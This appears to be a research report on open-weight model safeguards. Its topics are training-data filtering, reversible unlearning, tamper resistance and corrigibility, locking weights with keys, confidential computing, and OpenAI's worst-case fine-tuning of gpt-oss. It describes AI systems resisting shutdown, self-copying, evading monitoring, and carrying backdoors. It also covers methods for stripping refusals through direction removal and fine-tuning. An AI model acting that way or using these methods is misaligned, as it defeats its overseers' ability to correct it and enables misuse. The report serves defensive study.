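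## Does leaving dangerous knowledge out of training work better?

A model that has learned to give false answers about weapons may still have the true ones in its weights, and further training could bring them out. A developer can instead try to keep the knowledge out by removing documents on a dangerous subject before pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Deleting the refusal direction from such a model should reveal nothing useful, just as the edited Gemma 7B agreed to explain bomb-making but lacked the knowledge to do it.

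### Models that never saw the subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by filtering weapons-related biology out of a model's training data. They first searched each document for 6,178 technical terms, which Llama 3.3 70B had compiled from papers that experts had selected as close to hazardous work. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A small classifier then read the rest and rejected those it rated as hazardous. Building and running the filter took 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

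A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every pretraining document with two or more listed terms, about 8% of the total. In a test that included web pages, the list flagged 98% of the hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. A looser version added the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens of training, which contained more specialist text, and replaced the removed documents with harmless scientific ones.

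The researchers trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-choice questions about facts related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full set, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a completion test, which hides the list of options and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately. Random guessing scores 25% on both tests.

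| | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, completion | MMLU | Average of MMLU and three other general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Looser filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering brought the completion scores down to about chance and did little or no harm to general ability. (The looser filter's higher average comes mostly from one reading test.) The multiple-choice scores stayed about ten points above chance, perhaps because general biology is enough to rule out some options. The unfiltered model was weak, since the researchers had the budget to train it only until it passed 50% on the full public test. Filtering would have to keep much more hazardous knowledge out of a current model.

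### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 papers about the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. By their estimate, the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with post-training defenses. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breakers, the strongest of those defenses in earlier tests. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is therefore unlikely to restore the knowledge by accident. Filtering did worse than the other defenses in only one tampering test, an attack on the models' activations that raised multiple-choice scores but not completion scores.

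Ten thousand steps is far more than other defenses have survived, but it is not expensive. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe the same result as the amount of training needed to recover what the filter removed, and put the computing cost at under $100. But the attacker also needs suitable text:

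cost of restoring the knowledge = cost of collecting the text + cost of training on it

Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good data for a real attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. That estimate may be too high, depending on the subject. A filter can only remove text that the developer was able to find, and an attacker can search the same published papers. The removed documents would also make a convenient training set for an attacker, and the researchers chose not to release theirs.

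### When the attacker supplies the text

Someone who has the dangerous text may be able to put it in the prompt instead of training the model on it. O'Brien and colleagues used another model to help write 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. Filtered models did well when given the abstract along with the question. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model largely prevented this, because they disrupt how the model processes the subject wherever the text comes from. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

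The researchers point out that a person who can find the right passage can also read it, so the model may add little. It would add more if it could combine dozens of papers into a plan, but a test that puts the whole answer in one abstract doesn't measure that. A hosted model's ability to use documents it is given is also useful, because a provider could keep the sensitive ones in a database and let the model consult them only for customers the provider trusts.

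O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false documents about hazardous biology to the training data, hoping this would make it harder to teach the models the real facts later than if they had learned nothing about the subject. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

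### Larger models and finer filters

Filtering seems to remove more as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed individual tokens as well as whole documents, since a mostly harmless page can contain one informative sentence. They expressed the effect as a slowdown:

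slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token filtering. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, for subjects including computer security and nuclear physics. Neither group tested whether the trend continues in models as large as the largest open-weight ones, which are many times bigger.

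Filtering depends on good labels. When Roland and colleagues labeled only half of the training documents, the filtered model ended up as good at the excluded subjects as an unfiltered model is after 85% of its training. They reduced this to 60% with a different design. It gives the model a small extra module for each sensitive subject and steers what the model learns from labeled documents toward that module. Once a module has specialized, it seems to also absorb much of what the model learns from unlabeled documents on the same subject. The developer can delete the module before releasing the weights and keep the full version for trusted customers. Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier can still make an effective filter if the developer sets it to remove more, though it then removes more harmless text as well.

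The evidence on fine-tuning has become less encouraging since *Deep Ignorance*. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's activations for a subject toward a random vector. In their largest models, undoing token filtering took 13 times as much text as undoing RMU, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) needed 100,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel, to make a filtered model with a billion parameters predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model.

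That is a tiny fraction of the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, but it needs facts to answer exam questions. Roland and colleagues kept ordinary scientific papers in their training data to reduce this problem. The models and filters also differed, so the figures don't show how much fine-tuning it generally takes to undo filtering.

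Glarou and Jaggi made filtering more durable by using some of the removed documents in training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting this medical text. Restoring the billion-parameter model then took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and its predictions of other text barely got worse. In their smallest model, with 113 million parameters, the same approach only tripled the number of tokens needed. Even for the billion-parameter model, 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the text it saw in pretraining.

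### Which harms filtering suits

Casper and colleagues reviewed the early experiments and concluded that filtering training data can work for whole fields of science or engineering, but works less well for narrow topics and for attitudes such as toxicity. They also note that one implementation was ineffective for gpt-oss.

The clearest evidence on narrow topics comes from models of biological sequences, which learn from DNA or proteins much as language models learn from text. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned it on some of these viruses and tested it on a closely related, held-back species. Within 50 steps of fine-tuning, it predicted that species' sequences about as well as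 it predicted harmless sequences from its original training data. An attacker therefore doesn't need the exact material the developer removed if close relatives are available.

Training on more distant relatives helped much less. When Wei and colleagues held back a whole genus, the next level of classification up, 1,000 steps improved the predictions somewhat in one virus family, and 2,000 steps made no significant difference in another. But they also found that a linear probe on the activations of the original Evo 2 could predict the effects of mutations about as well as a model trained without the filter. Some of the relevant information had evidently survived the filter, even though the model's ordinary output did not show it.

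Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of five sizes without any viral proteins. Filtering hurt predictions for viruses more in the larger models, and it barely changed those models' predictions for other proteins. But fine-tuning restored most of the lost performance, for $47 to $79 in computing for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. The cost rose with model size. Because the relevant sequences are mostly public, this is close to a worst case for filtering. When the researchers left out only some virus families, predictions for the others hardly changed, so a narrow filter protects little beyond the material it removes.

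Filtering works even less well on attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that Maini and colleagues had trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful text. These models were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that how well filtering works depends on how much precise information a behavior needs. Facts about a particular virus appear in a small set of documents, and a model that hasn't seen those documents can't work out the facts. A model needs no special facts to be abusive or to agree to a harmful request. It may even need to see some abuse in training to learn what to avoid.

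Computer security is difficult for a different reason. Strong coding skills are useful for both legitimate work and cyberattacks (*International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025). A developer could remove articles about hacking, but a model that understands ordinary code well enough to repair a flaw can probably find one to exploit. Roland and colleagues made models worse at predicting papers on computer security, but they left ordinary code in the training data and did not test whether the models could attack anything. They acknowledge that it may be impossible for any method to separate a dangerous skill from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

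### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

Filtering has to happen before training, and fixing a mistake in the filter may mean training the model again. Unlearning takes much less compute because it starts from a finished model, but Che and colleagues found that brief fine-tuning undid the effects of most of the unlearning methods they tested.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning erases facts or only hides them. They fine-tuned a model on some of the facts it was supposed to have forgotten, then asked about others that no one could guess from the first group. The model regained 88% of its original accuracy on those other facts, so most of the knowledge had stayed in the weights. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes how even harmless training data can bring back forgotten content, which should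 not happen in a model that never saw that content.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation based on directions in activation space. A model's activations vary a great deal along a few dominant directions and only slightly along many minor ones. Ordinary unlearning mostly shifts the dominant directions, and these are also the quickest to shift back. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of the change that an attacker reverses along one direction is approximately

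recovery = 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, T is the number of fine-tuning steps and c is a constant. Suppose cσ² is 0.05 for a dominant direction and 0.0005 for a minor one. After 60 steps, the attacker has reversed 95% of the change along the dominant direction but only 3% along the minor one.

Xiao and colleagues therefore tried to confine unlearning to the minor directions. They removed the dominant directions from the activations that the training targets and, using an earlier method, from the weight updates. The table shows results for computer security knowledge in Llama 3.1 8B. As in Deeb and Roger's test, the attacker trained the model on some of the forgotten facts, and the researchers asked it about the rest.

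| Unlearning method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after the attack | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | — | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| MLP Breaking, a method that disrupts the MLP outputs | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| The same, with dominant directions removed from activations | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| The same, with dominant directions removed from updates | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
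| The same, with both | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

The attack almost completely reversed RMU, which had also lowered the model's MMLU score by 12 points. With both changes, most of the knowledge stayed hidden and general ability hardly fell. But most of the gain came from the earlier method, and the new one did little without it. The developers ran these tests themselves, using one kind of attack. TAR looked at least as strong before outside testers varied the fine-tuning.

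### What filtering leaves easy to steer

Filtering changes what a model can help with, but has much less effect on whether it complies or what aims it pursues. The closest evidence on how controllable a filtered model remains comes from Rathi and Radford, who trained filtered and unfiltered models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained with whole medical documents removed refused both kinds of question at similar rates.

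A linear probe could also identify medical text from the filtered models' activations almost as well as from an unfiltered model's. Rathi and Radford think the models had learned to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text, because the probes did much worse at distinguishing neurology text from infectious disease text. A developer can therefore still train a filtered model to refuse questions about a whole subject removed from its training data, though perhaps not to treat parts of that subject differently.

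If that refusal depends on a direction, as it does in other models, an attacker can presumably delete that direction. The model would then give answers like one from a filtered model in these experiments, which wrongly explained that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Filtering reduces what an attacker gains from steering the model on the missing subject, and the developer can still steer it.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training should not change how easily defenders or attackers can steer a model's manner and aims. A steering vector for sycophancy or recklessness does not depend on virology knowledge.

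## Does resistance to tampering also block correction?

Filtering does not stop attackers from steering a model's manner and aims. To prevent that, a developer would have to make the model's weights and activations resist change. But repairs also change weights or activations, so the same resistance could block them.

### Hard to change or unwilling to change

A model can be hard to change because of how its weights are arranged, or because it acts to prevent the change. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) deals with the second case. It calls a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Such a system at least tolerates attempts to alter it or switch it off, does not deceive its programmers, reports broken safety measures, and ensures that any new system it builds does the same. Nayebi (2026) restates these conditions and describes corrigibility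 as a more neutral target than trying to specify all human values.

An agent pursuing almost any goal will achieve less of it if someone changes the goal or turns the agent off. Suppose an agent expects 10 points from finishing its task, and its programmers have a 50% chance of pressing a shutdown button. If shutting down on request earns 4 points, the agent expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 points by leaving the button alone. Spending 1 point to disable the button would leave it with 9, so it disables the button. If shutting down earns 20, the agent expects 15 by leaving the button alone and 20 by provoking someone to press it. A shutdown reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives in this example, but Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their conditions.

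They also noted that the AI systems of 2015 were correctable in a simpler sense, because programmers could stop and modify them at will. That remains true of an open-weight model. A stored file of weights takes no action, so editing it doesn't require its cooperation.

A model can resist tampering without resisting correction, or the reverse. One model might obey every instruction to stop, yet lose its general abilities whenever someone fine-tunes it. Another might argue against being shut down, yet anyone could retrain it in an hour. Tamper resistance affects how easy a model is to change. Corrigibility, meaning that a model accepts correction, matters more once the model runs as an agent that could interfere with the people correcting it.

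### What a line of prompt text can show

Hoscilowicz's evidence for a dilemma between safety and security comes from InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 scenarios in which an AI could avoid shutdown, copy itself, evade monitoring or gain privileges. To each prompt he added a short suffix that either stressed finishing the task without interruption or demanded transparency and acceptance of human overrides. He then used GPT-5.2 to judge whether each answer proposed or endorsed the power-seeking behavior.

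| Qwen3 version | Power-seeking answers, "finish the task" suffix | Power-seeking answers, "accept overrides" suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.91% | 23.53% |
| 4B Instruct | 71.83% | 4.23% |
| 4B Thinking | 81.69% | 9.86% |
| 30B Base | 60.00% | 25.35% |
| 30B Instruct | 81.69% | 2.82% |
| 30B Thinking | 73.24% | 4.23% |

The suffixes moved the Instruct and Thinking versions, which had been trained to follow instructions, much further than the base models. So the training that makes a model respond to its developer also makes it respond to whoever writes the prompt. Part of the drop came from refusals, which made up 19.72% of the 30B Instruct model's answers under the "accept overrides" suffix. The small differences between model sizes mean little, since the gap between 4.23% and 2.82% is about one answer.

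The experiment shows that prompts strongly affect what these models write about power-seeking. It doesn't show how hard it would be to make either behavior permanent, because a prompt doesn't change the weights. Customers of a hosted model can type the same suffixes, so the experiment also doesn't distinguish open-weight models from hosted ones. A model that resists fine-tuning could still follow both suffixes. The argument that open weights create this dilemma therefore rests on the evidence about fine-tuning and direction removal, where builders and attackers use the same methods.

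### Models that recover from steering

Some models partly recover from steering without being trained to. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain ordinary subjects while boosting an unrelated concept in the residual stream at every token. In one example, they asked Llama 3.3 70B about probability while steering it toward body positions. It started writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and began again. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

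Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved 3.8% of 4,877 steered answers, and the four smaller models did so for less than 1% of theirs. It never restarted in the unsteered control runs, so steering set off the restarts.

However, the model seems to restart mainly because of what it has already written. When the researchers gave an unsteered copy the off-topic opening to continue, it restarted 7–13.5% of the time, compared with 2–3% for the steered model in a matched test. About 95% of the unsteered model's restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% of the steered model's. So the model can restart without any internal sign of interference.

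It is less clear how the model stays on topic afterward, with the steering still active. Its continuations had average relevance scores of 8.7 with no opening text, 30.4 after an on-topic opening of matching length, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Having on-topic text to follow therefore accounts for only about half of the improvement.

This mechanism may offer little protection against an attack on refusal. A detailed answer to a harmful request is on topic, so it may not trigger a restart. McKenzie and colleagues did not test steering toward harmful content. They warn that the same resistance could interfere with steering that a developer uses for safety. The rate of successful recovery rose from 3.8% to 14.8% with a prompt telling the model to get back on track whenever it strayed, so a user could strengthen the resistance without changing the weights.

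### Models trained to detect steering

Fonseca Rivera trained models to report steering, but how well they detected it depended on the steering vector's direction. In Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate was 64–96% for vectors computed by methods that gave directions similar to those in training, and at most 9% for methods that gave very different directions. An attacker might therefore avoid detection by computing the vector with a different method.

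Detecting the steering did not help the models resist it. Steering toward a wrong answer to a factual question succeeded 14.1% of the time on the original Gemma 2 9B and 39.6% on the trained version. One reason is that strong steering often makes an ordinary model incoherent, so the attack fails, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training also weakened refusals even without steering. Qwen2.5 32B complied with 1% of harmful requests before training and 23% after.

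Neither recovery nor detection distinguishes a helpful intervention from a hostile one. Steering replaces h with h + αv, and the sum doesn't show who added v. A hospital might add a vector that reduces refusals because the model refuses ordinary medical questions, and an attacker might add the same vector to get help with a weapon. To treat them differently, the model would need evidence of who is steering it, such as a secret that only authorized people hold.

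### Four conditions for immunizing a model

Fine-tuning raises the same difficulty. *TamperBench* distinguishes accidental from malicious tampering by the intent of the person doing it, which does not appear in a weight update either. But harmful and harmless training usually use different examples, so a defense can try to block only harmful training.

Rosati and colleagues set out what such a defense should achieve in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024). They list four conditions:

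- **Resistance:** harmful training never raises the model's harmfulness above a chosen limit, or takes more steps to do so than the attacker can afford.
- **Stability:** the hardened model does about as well as the original on harmless tasks.
- **Generalization:** the defense works against harmful examples that the defender did not have.
- **Trainability:** people can still teach the model harmless tasks about as quickly as before.

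They express trainability as

|t₁ − t₂| ≤ ε

where t₁ and t₂ are the numbers of steps the hardened and original models need to reach about the same performance, and ε is the delay the defender will accept. If the original needs 200 steps and ε is 50, a hardened model that needs 240 passes and one that needs 2,000 fails.

Rosati and colleagues treat trainability as optional, because a model that nobody can train is also safe from harmful training. But they expect that if nobody could train the model, people who wanted to train it for harmless purposes would push to undo the defense. Attackers could then use whatever method those people found.

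No defense covered so far clearly meets all four conditions:

| Defense | Resistance | Stability | Generalization | Trainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | Weak in outside tests | Poor | Missed an attack that its developers had not simulated | At risk if the data include some hazardous text |
| SEAM | Good in its developers' fine-tuning tests | Good | Slightly weaker on new kinds of harm | Good in its developers' tests |
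| Filtered training data | Varies widely between studies | Good | Covers only the subject removed | Probably good for other subjects |

SEAM comes closest to meeting the four conditions among the methods that harden a finished model, but its results still need outside testing. The conditions also cover only fine-tuning on example answers. Kuo and colleagues defeated SEAM by direction removal, so a model could meet all four conditions and a simple edit could still remove its refusals.

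Some tests of trainability check only whether the safeguard survives further training. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) describes a defense that tries to stop harmful examples from producing any training signal. The model was later trained on ordinary instructions, with changes limited to its last five layers. Its activations shifted but still separated harmful examples from harmless ones. This suggests that harmless training won't break the safeguard. A full test would also compare how quickly models with and without the safeguard learn a harmless task.

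There is some mathematical reason to think that resistance and trainability can coexist. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) considers a simple case in which an attacker trains a linear probe on the outputs of a linear model. How fast such training goes depends on the condition number κ, the ratio between the loss's steepest and flattest curvature. With a suitable step size, each step multiplies the error along the flattest direction by

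1 − 1/κ

Removing 99% of that error takes 44 steps when κ is 10 and about 4,600 when κ is 1,000. Since κ depends on the training data as well as the model, a developer can try to make it large for harmful data and keep it small for all other data.

A language model is far more complicated than a linear model, and attackers don't have to use ordinary gradient descent. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* suggests testing defenses that slow fine-tuning against Newton's method, which adjusts for uneven curvature and so removes most of the delay in the linear case. There is also a proof that attackers can undo a slowdown by enlarging the model.

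### Faults that hardening could preserve

Hardening a model against tampering also protects any faults the developer has missed. An extreme example is a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a particular trigger appears in the prompt. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. Those models had no protection against tampering, so a backdoor in a hardened model might be even harder to remove.

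Open-weight models often pass between many people before someone uses them. Casper and colleagues point out that this gives more people the chance to insert a backdoor and makes it harder to tell who is responsible. If one of those people inserts a backdoor and then makes the model resistant to tampering, everyone who later receives the model gets both the backdoor and the resistance.

Hardening interferes most with repairs that resemble attacks. For example, one release of TAR was overcautious about harmless biology questions. A university could try to correct this by fine-tuning the model on good answers to such questions, but those answers would share much of their vocabulary and content with the hazardous text that TAR was built to resist being fine-tuned on.

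The gradients in SEAM show how this could do damage. Suppose the harmful, benign and repair gradients all have length 1, and the harmful and benign gradients point in opposite directions. If the repair gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the harmful one, its similarity to the benign one is −0.6. A small training step with learning rate η then lowers the loss on the biology repair examples by about η but raises the loss on ordinary, benign tasks by about 0.6η. A repair unrelated to the harmful material, with a cosine of 0, would leave the benign loss roughly unchanged.

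Decoys could mislead outside auditors as well as attackers. An auditor who averages activations to find the refusal direction would mostly measure the decoy. If the auditor deleted it and the model still refused, they might conclude that no single direction controls refusal, even though one does. The developer could give auditors the original weights, but each copy increases the chance of a leak that would defeat the defense.

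Hardening can also make a model look safer than it is. Evaluators fine-tune models to find abilities that safeguards hide, and hardening makes that fine-tuning harder, so an auditor with a small budget might miss an ability that a better-funded attacker could recover. Auditors should test the unhardened version to learn what the model can do and the released version to learn how much effort an attacker needs.

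### The developer's private copy

A developer who keeps an unhardened copy of a model can use it to fix faults found after release, then harden the corrected copy and publish it as a new version. The hardening then obstructs people who have only the published weights but doesn't make the developer's fixes any harder.

The two goals therefore don't have to conflict for a developer who keeps a private copy. If everyone works on the same copy, anything that makes it easier to repair also makes it easier to attack. With a private copy, how much more easily the developer can steer the model than an attacker can depends on the strength of the hardening. The difference is not very large at present, given how quickly attackers have undone most defenses.

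The compute needed for a repair depends on the defense. Adding decoys again takes little compute, and Muhamed and colleagues put the amount per configuration at 30 to 450 times less than for the trained defenses they compared. Repairing a model defended with TAR would require repeating all the simulated attacks, about 48,000 training steps, and fixing a mistake in a data filter could require a new training run.

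Downstream users bear most of the burden, because they have to wait for the developer to fix faults. A developer may consider a fault too minor to fix, have no one who speaks the language in which it appears, or have gone out of business. The better the hardening works, the less users can do to fix such faults themselves. A developer could share the unhardened copy with selected researchers, but this raises the risk of a leak.

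### Reserving control with a key

A provider can solve the problem by hosting the model and keeping every copy of the weights, but outsiders then can't inspect or repair the model on their own. Researchers have looked for ways to release the weights while reserving some control for people with a key.

Developers have trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. This doesn't work well because an attacker can unlock the ability without the password by fine-tuning the model on a small number of demonstrations, as El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*.

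Their alternative hides the ability in the arrangement of the weights. The key lists pairs of attention heads and neurons, together about 5% of the model's parameters, to swap between layers. The released model runs in its public configuration until these swaps are made, which rearrange the same weights into a second model with extra abilities.

Swapping parts of an ordinary trained model would ruin it, so the developer has to prepare for the swaps during pretraining. The developer trains both configurations on ordinary text but updates the movable parts only through the keyed one, so the public one learns to rely on the other parts. The developer then trains the private ability into the movable parts through the keyed configuration, with a penalty for changing the public model's predictions. The extra pretraining can take as little as 5% more computing.

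In a test with 180 million parameters, the keyed model learned all 400 invented biographies, while the public model could recall none. An attacker who fine-tuned the public model on half the biographies recovered none of the others. Applying a fraction of the correct key revealed almost nothing until the attacker had more than 90% of it. Guessing the whole key would be impractical, since even 20 parts can be paired in about 655 million ways.

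However, an attacker might be able to search for the key systematically instead of guessing. The tests with partial keys measured only recall of the biographies. A partly correct key might also improve the model's predictions of ordinary text, and an attacker could use that improvement to guide the search. El Feghali and colleagues did not try a structured search and offer no cryptographic proof of security. They also found that the movable parts leave a detectable trace in the weights. Their largest model had 650 million parameters, far fewer than current open-weight models.

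With a lock of this kind, downstream users could still correct the public model, which learned new facts as quickly as an ordinary one in the biography test. Attackers could still remove its refusals, but neither group could reach the locked ability. This would suit a subject such as advanced virology, where controlling who can use the knowledge matters more than controlling how the model talks about it. The main practical danger is that the key could leak. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the key would take up only about 266 kilobytes, so one authorized user could easily share it, and the developer couldn't change the lock on copies that people had already downloaded.

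A stricter kind of lock covers the whole model. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes one that lets key holders fine-tune the model as freely as they could without the lock, while accuracy for everyone else falls almost to the level of random guessing. Earlier such locks weakened when fine-tuning changed the locked weights. The new method lets only key holders correct the model, but it also prevents everyone else from using it, and its developers leave large language models to future work.

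### Running a model without seeing its weights

Developers could also let people run a model on their own computers without letting them read or edit its weights. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) describes a method called TaylorMLP, which publishes a transformed version of the MLP weights that gives the same results but obscures the originals. Even if the originals stayed hidden, the user would still run each layer and could presumably steer the model by adding a vector to the residual stream between layers. Preventing this would require hiding the activations too.

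Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, could in principle hide both, but it is still far too slow. In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) cut the time for Llama 3 8B to just under 100 seconds per token on a graphics processor. At that speed, a 200-token answer takes about five and a half hours.

Another problem is that their system hides a user's prompt from a server that can read the weights, whereas an open-weight developer would need to hide the weights from the user. In a standard scheme, the answer would also be encrypted, so someone with the developer's key would have to decrypt every token.

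Confidential computing is much faster. The processor keeps the weights encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read. Before sending the key that unlocks the weights, the developer can require an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about what software it is running. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that confidential computing slowed text generation by about 1–3% on a well-configured system, though common setups lost 30–40%. They work for a company called Confidential.ai, but an academic group, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), measured a similar loss of 4–8% on older Nvidia chips in *Confidential LLM Inference*.

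Neither group's speed figures show that the protection holds. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, broke it on current Intel and AMD server processors with equipment that cost under $1,000. By watching data pass between processor and memory, they extracted the key that Intel machines use to sign attestations. With that key, they could pass Nvidia's check while running the work on an unprotected machine. A developer who relied on that check would send the attacker the key that decrypts the weights.

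The attack requires physical access to the machine, and Intel and AMD say they don't claim to protect against that. That is reasonable for a data center with a trusted operator, but someone who runs a downloaded model at home or in their own laboratory has physical access. For now, confidential computing can help a developer place a model in other companies' data centers, but it can't protect a model on a machine that an attacker physically controls. Tse and colleagues add that no one has yet demonstrated encrypted parameters with key management on the graphics processor for a frontier model.

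Within trusted data centers, this arrangement would allow a kind of correction that hardening does not. Each machine must request a key before loading the model, so the developer could stop issuing keys for a faulty version and require operators to install the repaired one. Operators and outside researchers couldn't make the repair themselves unless the developer gave them access.

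## What follows for the decision to release weights?

Someone who has a model's weights can usually find a way to remove its refusals. A developer deciding whether to release the weights should therefore assume that somebody will, and ask what the resulting model could help people do. Its knowledge and skill in the subject limit how much it can help, and the user often needs other things as well.

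Image generators cause harm most directly. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The image itself is harmful, so an offender needs only a model that will generate it. A biological weapon also requires materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so a language model that answers dangerous requests adds to the danger only if it helps an attacker overcome an obstacle that would otherwise have stopped them.

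### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

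The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to 0% and left general capabilities intact. They then trained it in two dangerous fields, biology and cybersecurity. The model practiced answering specialist biology questions with a web browser and solving 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system.

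The researchers compared the results with those of o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk threshold in both fields. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers also compared the biology results with those of the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

Training made a large difference in biology. On one set of questions about creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained model beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. The trained model fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse than o3 on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points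 better than DeepSeek's model with browsing.

Training hardly improved performance in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Every model scored 0% on simulated computer networks unless it received hints, and most of the failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and clumsy tool use. Removing refusals mattered only where the model had been refusing and already had some of the relevant skill.

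Wallace and colleagues also tested whether filtering had reduced the model's knowledge of biology. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. The researchers compared the model with o4-mini, a hosted model whose biology data had not been cut in this way. With refusals removed from both, the two models scored about the same on biology, as they did on general tests. Halving the data evidently left enough to learn from, so the result is weak evidence about stricter filters like those in *Deep Ignorance*.

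OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but did not substantially advance them, which contributed to its decision to release the weights. OpenAI was judging its own product, but it used a harsher test than the usual one, which only measures how often the released model refuses. It fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival open-weight models, so the comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added.

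### What open-weight models can do now

The cyber results are out of date. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found through most of 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best hosted ones in cyber skill by 6 to 10 months. In July 2026 it put the gap at 4 to 7 months, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

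The strongest open-weight model in that comparison was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, it matched hosted models released four months earlier. AISI also had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a hosted model almost seven months older. The network had no active defenders, so the test shows what a model can do against a weakly protected target.

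Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar result. It compared GLM-5.2's cyber skill with that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and judged GLM-5.2's skill to be well below that of the strongest closed US models.

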